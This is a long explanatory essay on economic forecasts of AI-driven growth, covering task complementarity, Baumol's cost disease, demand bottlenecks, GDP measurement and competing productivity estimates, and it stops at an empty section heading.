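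Another reader asks who would buy all the goods, since people don't need a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. He also expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting to avoid falling behind their rivals, but the input-output tables provide no evidence for this political prediction.

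All these calculations assume that AI and robots can do every job that production requires. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks the analysis provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. He also argues that a few remaining human tasks would not limit growth much at first. If people still had to do one in twenty tasks, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, provided that everyone could move to the remaining tasks.

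## Why tasks that stay slow could hold back the whole economy

Many economists doubt the assumption behind Binder's growth rates, that machines will soon do every job. They expect people to keep some jobs for decades, and think these jobs would hold back the whole economy however cheap everything else became. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this argument.

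### How easily one task can replace another

Two tasks are complements if doing more of one is of little use without more of the other. A hospital with unlimited software still needs nurses. Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage increase in the amount of one input buyers use relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of one half, halving the price of software relative to nursing leads hospitals to use 41 percent more software per nurse, but because each unit costs half as much, they spend 29 percent less on software per nurse. At an elasticity of one, that spending would stay the same, and above one it would rise.

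Suppose an economy has two tasks that each account for half of spending, and the elasticity between them is one half. If a and b are the amounts of the two tasks relative to their starting levels, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

The same equation gives the average speed of a trip that takes half an hour by train and half an hour on foot. An infinitely fast train would cut the trip to half an hour, doubling the average speed. Likewise, if the first task becomes free and unlimited but the second doesn't improve, output only doubles. A doubling over ten years is growth of 7 percent a year. Over thirty years it is 2.3 percent a year, not much more than the usual growth of US income per person.

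The table shows how much output rises for other elasticities and for smaller improvements in the first task.

| Improvement in the first task | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.3 times | 2.0 times | 4.5 times | 10 times |
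| Unlimited | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times | Unlimited |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, a task that doesn't improve sets a ceiling on output. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth uses a formula with an elasticity of exactly one, which has no such ceiling.

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti extend the calculation to tasks of any size. As Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, if tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, and the amount of all other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of

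(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider AI that does half of all human work, roughly everything people do at a computer. That work accounts for a third of output. Making it free would raise output by 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75.

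The result depends heavily on the elasticity between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. These values should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because a firm can also respond to expensive labour by handing whole tasks to machines. But the studies cover ordinary changes in prices and wages, and buyers may find more ways to avoid an expensive task when everything else becomes a thousand times cheaper.

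Computers provide a second piece of evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one predicts such a fall. But the figures predate most of the data-centre boom, and it's too early to know whether it will reverse the trend.

### Why fast-growing sectors shrink

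In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slower growth, such as many services, expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease because the slow services grow more expensive relative to everything else. Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that growth may come to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

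This happens in the two-task economy if the first task improves by 10 percent a year, the second does not improve, and the elasticity is again one half.

| Year | Share of spending on the fast task | Growth of output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 10 | 28 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 20 | 13 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 30 | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |

Economic growth slows even though the fast task keeps improving at the same rate, because by year 30 the task is so cheap that further improvement saves very little.

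An economy can avoid this by automating more tasks. Each newly automated task moves from the slow group to the fast one, which raises the fast group's share of spending again. Aghion and colleagues show that the two effects can balance, so that growth stays steady and machines' share of income stays constant, well below 100 percent, even when machines do almost everything. The same applies to research, where a few tasks that need people can prevent explosive growth, much as physical experiments limit the gains in Benjamin Jones's laboratory.

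### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. For what they call a "heroic measurement", they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each part of the economy, including only tasks that people could do in principle and that already existed decades ago. The tool then classified each task, decade by decade, by whether machines did it.

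According to the answers, 33 percent of tasks across US private business were automated in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share fell from 67 to 19 percent, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was about 4 percent.

Jones and Tonetti combined these rates with official data on output, wages and capital. They found that machines have improved at their tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in business as a whole and 9.5 in the computer industry. The gain from switching a task to a machine comes only after the switch, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same, and the task then improves at the machine's pace. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent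 of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

The weakest part of this work is its use of ChatGPT to measure automation. Jones and Tonetti found that if the true automation rate were half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' advantage over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving almost nothing of the main finding. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a consistent overestimate of automation.

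### How long the acceleration takes

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research, which leads to more ideas. They run it once with machines improving at their past rate in business as a whole, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | All machines as in business overall | All machines as in the computer industry |
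|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people, per task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Above 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income per person becomes infinite | After 2100, if machines can do every task | Before 2060, if machines can do every task |

In the slower case, income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, put the gain at 19 percent, and Jones and Tonetti warned then that the numbers would change. (A further version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), appeared in November.) Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people forever makes hardly any difference in this case for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything. Otherwise, it eventually sinks to the rate at which people themselves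 improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

In the faster case, growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, because the case assumes that machines outside the computer industry improve faster than they ever have.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. It plays the same role as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition, so growth explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is 0.95 in the slower case and 2.06 in the faster one. If Φ is below one and the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is Φ/(1−Φ) percent a year, or 19 percent in the slower case. So even a simple continuation of past automation leads to extremely fast growth in this model, but the economy takes far more than a century to get there.

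A value so close to one makes the long-run result fragile. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1−σ)) / 3

where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, it would be 1.3, and growth would explode. If ChatGPT had overstated automation by a factor of two, it would be 0.57, and long-run growth would be 1.3 percent a year. The slow start is more robust than the eventual outcome, since Φ is about 2 in the computer case and the explosion still takes decades.

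*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, presents the argument to a wider audience. Charles Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that growth may well accelerate, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The term goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a talk in May, Jones gave the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but their numbers and pay have since risen because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

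In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), the journal's managing editor concludes that AI will add little to growth in the medium term. Jones, though, expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks serious harm could arrive well before the benefits, since damaging one essential link can be enough to cause it.

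Jones has worked for Anthropic since mid-2026. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors on the explosion condition, also joined the company. Anthropic therefore employs a leading author from each side of this debate, though both published their main arguments before joining.

### What happens if workers change jobs

The calculation in which free cognitive work raises output by only 19 percent leaves the amount of all other work unchanged. But people whose work AI takes over can do other work. If the freed third of the economy's resources moved to the remaining two thirds and were just as useful there, those tasks would get 50 percent more input, and output would rise by nearly 80 percent instead of 19.

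Binder argues that an economy could still grow twentyfold if people started out doing all the work and AI then did 95 percent of it in unlimited quantity, leaving people one task in twenty.

| Elasticity | Workers stay away from the remaining tasks | Everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

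Binder's twentyfold gain is thus the lowest ceiling, which applies when an economy can't substitute one task for another at all. At every elasticity of substitution, moving the workers makes the gain twenty times as large.

In practice the remaining tasks would probably be hard to learn, or ones that few people do well. A programmer can't become an electrician in a month, and twenty times as many electricians would also need twenty times as many tools. Workers in Binder's economy would have some time to adjust, because output doubles every 2.2 years, allowing for consumption and construction delays, and so takes nearly ten years to grow twentyfold. Binder expects engineers to have automated most of the remaining tasks by then.

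The effect also depends on which tasks remain. Binder accepts that singing or looking after children may stay human and become very expensive, but points out that a factory needs neither. Physical production could therefore keep growing while some services hardly improved. An essential task within the supply chain, such as repairing machines that weren't designed for robots to work on, would be a much greater obstacle.

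Binder's reply is strong against the calculation for free cognitive work but weaker against the simulations, because Jones and Tonetti let workers move in the simulations. Growth in the simulations is slow mainly because machines take over so few additional tasks each year.

### How fast AI would have to take over the rest

Davidson and colleagues' answer to bottlenecks is that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model makes it possible to work out how fast that is. If machines are plentiful and workers' share of income stays constant, then

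growth of output per worker = x/(1−σ)

plus whatever people gain by getting better at their own tasks. Each automated task lets people concentrate on the tasks that are left, which are the ones that limit output. With x at 1.7 percent and an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives 2.4 percent a year, close to the past growth of US output per worker. The table shows the pace that faster growth would require, with compounding.

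| Growth of output per worker | Remaining tasks automated each year, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.5 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 30 percent | 17 percent | 12 percent |
| 100 percent | 38 percent | 29 percent |

At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year therefore requires AI to take over tasks about ten times as fast as machines have since 1950. After ten years at that pace, people would do only 16 percent of the tasks they started with. That pace would only hold growth at 30 percent. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over a larger percentage of the remaining tasks each year, and for output to become infinite, people would have to have no essential tasks left.

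In the formula, the pace of automation matters more than the exact elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth by 40 percent, while automating tasks ten times as fast increases it tenfold.

One measure of how much work AI can automate has recently moved much faster than the table requires. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of projects that still needed a person fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, a 40 percent drop in 13 months. If AI took over the whole economy's remaining tasks at that speed, output per worker would nearly double in a year.

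A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that clients can hand over 41.3 percent of their projects, because they don't know in advance which results will be good enough and someone has to check them all. The index also measures only what a model can do, and a company may take years to reorganise its work around that.

The rise is also steep partly because a project counts only if the whole project is completed. If a project has twenty steps that must all go well, an agent that gets each step right 83 percent of the time completes about 2.5 percent of projects. At just under 96 percent per step, it completes about 41 percent. Clients care about finished projects, so this scoring is fair, but it means a moderate gain in per-step reliability can look like a sudden takeover of work.

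The largest omission is work that people can't do from a computer. The index contains nothing like Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for several decades, which include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) nevertheless predicts that AI will exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario, in a later version than the one in the table, reaches 13 percent by then. Bayesian Investor thinks different expectations about general-purpose robots explain nearly all of this gap. Once human labour stops being the weak link, the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters, and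 things like energy will limit growth instead.

That prediction extends the rapid progress on digital tasks to physical tasks, where there is much less evidence of it. If AI took over the half of human work that people do at a computer and robots took over none of the rest, output per worker could rise at most 2.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, even if every office worker moved to a physical job. Spread over ten years, that gain would be about 10 percent growth a year, and it would then stop unless robots began to take over physical work.

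## From greater capacity to measured growth

Even if AI and robots could do every task, greater capacity alone would not raise gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, because GDP counts what producers actually make, valued at market prices. Suppose AI would let a carmaker build 200,000 cars a year instead of 100,000. For output to double, managers have to adopt the system and reorganise the plant around it, investors have to pay for the new machines, the government has to permit the new process, and customers have to want another 100,000 cars at a price that covers the cost of making them. Statisticians then have to work out how much of the change in sales comes from the number of cars, their quality and their price.

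### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. (They have also bet money against very fast US growth.)

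Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 percent | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30 percent | 51 times | 2,600 times |

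A slow start makes these levels harder to reach. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for the economy to double. The exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on intuitions formed during a long period of slow growth.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once.

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy. Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags" instead, and reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers joining the economy.
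2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. They might spend more on messy jobs that machines can't do, on services for which they want a human being, or on goods that need scarce physical inputs. These would then become the weak links.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it. Workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, and a firm that expects weak sales has little reason to build a factory.
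4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value. The danger is real enough that, as Binder mentions, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over the models' hacking abilities.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research. Slow experiments, or ideas that keep getting harder to find, could prevent this.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 33 percent of the time. But they are not independent, because AI that could do most jobs would probably also be good at research. Fast growth may not need all five. Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year without any new technology, so it doesn't depend on automated research.

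Cyber incidents also seem a smaller obstacle than the others. An attack that stopped a tenth of all production for a month would reduce that year's output by about 0.8 percent. To keep growth in single digits, attacks would have to be much larger, happen often, or deter firms from using AI. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how fast firms automate and on what people buy.

### Who buys the output

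Total income equals total output, so people together always earn enough to buy what the economy produces, but they may not want to spend it all. Workers spend most of their pay, while owners of capital save a larger share of their income, and automation moves income from workers to owners. Owners can also create demand by investing their savings, but they will do so only if they expect a profit.

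*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, argues that weak consumer demand could eventually stop automation. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment, which leaves a smaller share for consumers, whose purchases reward innovation.

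Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100 billion, of which people consume $80 billion and firms invest $20 billion. After a wave of automation, it produces $120 billion but invests half, so consumption falls to $60 billion. A company can now spend $7 billion to automate another task in making consumer goods, and would receive a tenth of all consumer spending for one year in return. Before the wave of automation, it would have received $8 billion and gone ahead. Now it would receive only $6 billion, so it leaves the task to people, even though the technology works and the economy is larger.

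The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes simulations by Rungcharoenkitkul that work on this principle. In them, AI can take over a rising share of tasks, and workers and capital owners spend different shares of any extra income. Firms look ahead and invest in innovation as long as they expect the profits to cover the cost. Rungcharoenkitkul uses standard values for markups, product turnover and how long an innovation stays profitable, then creates four scenarios by varying how much AI can automate and how far innovation depends on consumer demand.

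| Scenario | Economic growth | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2 percent a year | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its old level |

The natural rate of interest is the rate that keeps inflation stable when the economy is running normally. Workers' share of income falls towards zero with transformative AI. In the demand bottleneck scenario, automation stalls, so their share falls less, but it still ends up lower than under business as usual.

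Growth and interest rates rise at first in both the explosive scenario and the bottleneck, so a few years of faster growth would not reveal which one an economy was in. The simulations also can't show how likely a bottleneck is, because the outcome depends on values that nobody knows yet. According to the BIS, these include how much AI profits depend on consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how soon AI products become obsolete.

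Consumption can recover quickly even if consumers get a smaller share of output. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and consumption would double with it. At that pace, consumption in the example would rise from 60 back to 80 in about eight months. A company that foresaw this would have good reason to automate the next task. But the recovery happens only if other companies keep investing too, and in Rungcharoenkitkul's bottleneck they stop because each expects the consumer market to stay weak.

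Total wages could also keep rising. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Total wages are still higher than before if output has grown by more than a third, which takes just over two years at the 15 percent annual growth the scenario reaches.

Firms may damage demand by automating too much as well as by investing too little. For example, ten firms might each replace $10 million of wages with AI that costs $4 million, saving $6 million each. Suppose each firm's workers then spend $8 million less, that loss is spread equally across the ten firms, and nobody else spends more. A firm that automates alone loses only $0.8 million in sales, but if all ten automate, each loses $8 million. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that more productive AI makes this problem worse.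 Each firm automates partly to win customers from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when the rivals do the same.

The example depends on nobody spending the money that the firms save, and governments and central banks can influence whether it is spent. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that lower interest rates can turn a slump caused by AI into a boom, although AI makes the choice between inflation and unemployment harder at first. Imas also models the demand problem in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and concludes that the economy would shrink only under unrealistic conditions. Under milder conditions, weak demand could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

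### How quickly organisations change

Firms have been slow to turn AI's abilities into output. The BIS reports that studies of single tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50 percent, while most estimates of the gain in economy-wide productivity growth are below 1 percent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI capabilities. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. They criticise many AI company leaders for assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They also criticise people who treat present professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

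In medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues treat this delay as the start of the analysis, and the next step is to ask whether regulators could accept more computer simulations or reorganise how they review drugs. If drug discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery instant cuts the total from twelve years to eight. Halving the length of trials also cuts it to eight, without any better AI, and doing both cuts it to four.

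Their article sets out a position and announces a research organisation to study it, so it provides little new evidence on how fast institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor developed the underlying idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The American factories that became less productive after adopting AI give some support to their view, although those factories used older systems.

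Binder accepts that adoption takes time but thinks this will only delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years of adoption hardly matter compared with that uncertainty. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because firms can give them tasks without rebuilding everything around them. Moll and Imas reject this comparison. In Binder's favour, people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a company that buys AI subscriptions for all its staff in a day can still take years to change what they do.

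If adopting AI brings a one-time gain in productivity, slow adoption both delays growth and lowers its rate while firms are adopting. A threefold rise in productivity works out to about 12 percent a year if firms adopt AI over ten years, but less than 3 percent a year if they take forty.

The result is different if the adopters can keep expanding by themselves, like the automated sector in Binder's transition model, which could outgrow the rest of the economy even if no other firm changed. Binder's argument is therefore much stronger for factories that can build more factories than for AI that makes existing offices more efficient, which is the source of most gains available now.

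### Competition and regulation

Competition gives firms and states a reason to expand even when consumers don't need more goods. A company that pays out its profits may lose its market to one that reinvests them. A state may want more factories for military strength, and with output doubling every year, a state two years ahead produces four times as much. If competition leads owners to keep reinvesting most of what their machines make, as Binder expects, the demand bottleneck would be weaker, because governments and other companies would buy the machines that consumers don't.

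But competition can also lead firms to invest too much too early. The BIS expects the five largest cloud-computing companies to spend over a trillion dollars in total on AI in 2025 and 2026, partly because they believe only a few companies will dominate the market. If each builds for a market share that only one can have, the industry as a whole may lose money. The BIS compares the boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when investors were right about the technology but put in more than it could repay. Both booms ended in recessions. The railways remained useful afterwards, but AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a long slump would leave much less usable capacity behind.

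Regulation could slow growth more deliberately, but Binder thinks it would mostly move construction elsewhere. If one US state bans automated factories, investors can build them in another, and if the United States bans them, China can gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out.

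A small group of permissive countries could raise the growth rate of the whole world economy. If countries with a tenth of world output grew by 30 percent a year and the rest by 2 percent, the world economy would grow by 4.8 percent at first and by nearly 18 percent ten years later.

Binder's claim that an automated economy could grow almost anywhere is harder to accept while only a few companies can make advanced chips and the machines that print them. US export controls have already limited what Huawei can build in China. If a few governments agreed to restrict these supplies, they could slow construction far beyond their borders, at least until other countries learned to make their own. Many rules also apply where a product is used rather than where it is made. A drug company can move its laboratory abroad but still needs approval in every country where it wants to sell the drug. Strict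 rules on medicine, housing or transport can therefore hold back a country's growth even if its neighbours have none.

### Why GDP can grow more slowly than physical output

Suppose people buy only two things, manufactured goods and hours of personal care. Over ten years, automation raises the output of goods tenfold and lowers their price by 95 percent, while the output and price of care stay the same.

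| | Before | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 100 units at $1 | 1,000 units at $0.05 |
| Care | 100 hours at $1 | 100 hours at $1 |
| Total spending | $200 | $150 |

Total spending has fallen by a quarter, although people have everything they had before and 900 more goods. Statisticians correct for this by holding prices constant, but the result depends on which prices they choose. Output has risen 5.5-fold at the old prices, from $200 to $1,100, but only 1.4-fold at the new prices, from $105 to $150.

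US statisticians average the two methods for each pair of neighbouring years and then multiply the yearly results. If quantities and prices change at a steady pace, this gives a 2.6-fold rise in GDP over the ten years, or 10 percent a year, while the output of goods grows by 26 percent a year. GDP growth slows from about 12 percent in the first year to 8 percent in the last because goods make up a shrinking share of spending.

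This result is fair if the aim is to measure what people value, since a household with twenty chairs gains little from another. But it is a poor guide to how many drones or power stations a country can build. Binder therefore doesn't convert physical output into GDP, arguing that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price.

In the meantime, GDP can also mismeasure the effects of AI. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that the data can overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider benefits. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if customers rarely use it. But companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment, so a model that will be useful for years may add nothing to GDP when a company creates it. Moll and Imas agree that GDP may miss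 some gains in welfare. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence goes further in an interview with the Business Times, saying that the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics (Khanna, *Now you see it, now you don't*, 2026).

Binder's yearly doubling and Moll and Imas's single-digit growth could both happen in the same year. If the output of automated goods doubled and nothing else grew, GDP would rise by less than 10 percent as long as those goods made up less than about 14 percent of spending. If they made up half, GDP would rise by about 41 percent. The share would probably be small if the goods were mainly for households that already had enough of them, and large if companies and governments kept buying machines to build more.

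## What growth forecasts assume, and what the data show so far

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than 20 points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them. Much of the gap comes from a few inputs the forecasters had to choose, and some of those inputs are already out of date.

### One formula, two answers

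Two of the best-known forecasts, both from 2024, use the same formula. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu found that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 1 percent in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel found a gain about ten times as large. The formula treats AI as a way to make existing tasks cheaper:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where AI pays × cost saving × labour's share of costs

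The forecast rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds that, for small changes, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage saved times the task's share of total spending. If a task accounts for 1 percent of spending and becomes 30 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.3 percent. The forecast also multiplies by labour's share of costs, because AI saves labour costs, which are only part of the total.

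MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs. The last column adds the mid-2026 estimates that Korinek and colleagues use as the starting point in their scenarios for Anthropic.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20 percent | 60 percent | 14 percent |
| Share of those where AI pays (mid-2026: is in use) | 23 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent |
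| Cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 26 to 36 percent |
| Labour's share | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain | 0.66 percent in ten years | 6.8 percent in ten years | About 0.3 percent so far |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57. Their first input is three times his, the second 2.2 times and the third 1.5 times. Multiplied together, these modest differences account for nearly all of the tenfold gap between the results.

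Acemoglu's first input is the most clearly out of date. His 20 percent came from a 2023 study of what language models could help with, before they could work for hours as agents. The 14 percent for mid-2026 covers only tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude a good deal, and it counts assistance at half weight. Korinek and colleagues put the high end of what AI could feasibly affect near 50 percent. Acemoglu's cost saving now looks low too, since it is at the bottom of the range Korinek and colleagues draw from field trials and leading firms.

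The second input is still uncertain. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to language models, but companies are not yet close to using AI in half the cases where it could help. This input greatly limits the gain. Even if AI could affect 50 percent of tasks, productivity would rise by only 1.7 percent in ten years with Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged.

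Both forecasts leave out new products and automated research. Their productivity estimates also exclude the effect of companies investing in more machines, which would raise the gain in output per worker to about 1 percent with Acemoglu's inputs and 10 percent with Aghion and Bunel's.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues add a labour market and a supply of capital to this approach in a model they published through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people judge AI's potential. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

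| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| All work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
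| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |

The model behind the extreme scenario has no loop in which AI improves AI, so the scenario doesn't show that self-improving AI would cause fast growth. Korinek and colleagues choose the gain on each task in advance and write that any effect of self-improvement is "hard-coded" into that gain. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the scenario would likely require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. Doubts that the software loop can go that far are therefore also reasons to doubt the 32 percent figure.

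The model does let AI speed up ordinary research, but only weakly. Research gets a nearly fixed share of GDP, so a richer economy spends more on it. In the extreme scenario this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but by 2030 it has risen by only 0.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues call such effects a likely lower bound. (Research matters far more in the explosion condition.)

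Most of the extra output comes from capital. In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is 13 percent higher by 2030, but the capital stock is 56 percent higher, because companies buy computers and other equipment to do the automated work. The model assumes that a 1 percent rise in the rent on capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If capital is harder to add, GDP rises much less.

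| Extra capital for each 1 percent rise in its rent | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.4 percent | 21.3 percent |
| 3 percent (main case) | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| 6 percent | 9.1 percent | 37.2 percent |
| Unlimited | 10.0 percent | 43.3 percent |

Korinek and colleagues concede that their main value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by noting that investors around the world finance data centres, which take a year or two to build. Current shortages of memory and grid connections are a reason to take the top row seriously. In that row, the average wage in the extreme scenario is also 9 percent lower than it would be without AI.

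Economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about which way the model errs. According to Anthropic, some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what the data already show, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model leaves out advanced robots, so it can't be used to test the idea of factories that build factories.

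### RAND's simulations of AI tools and AI agents

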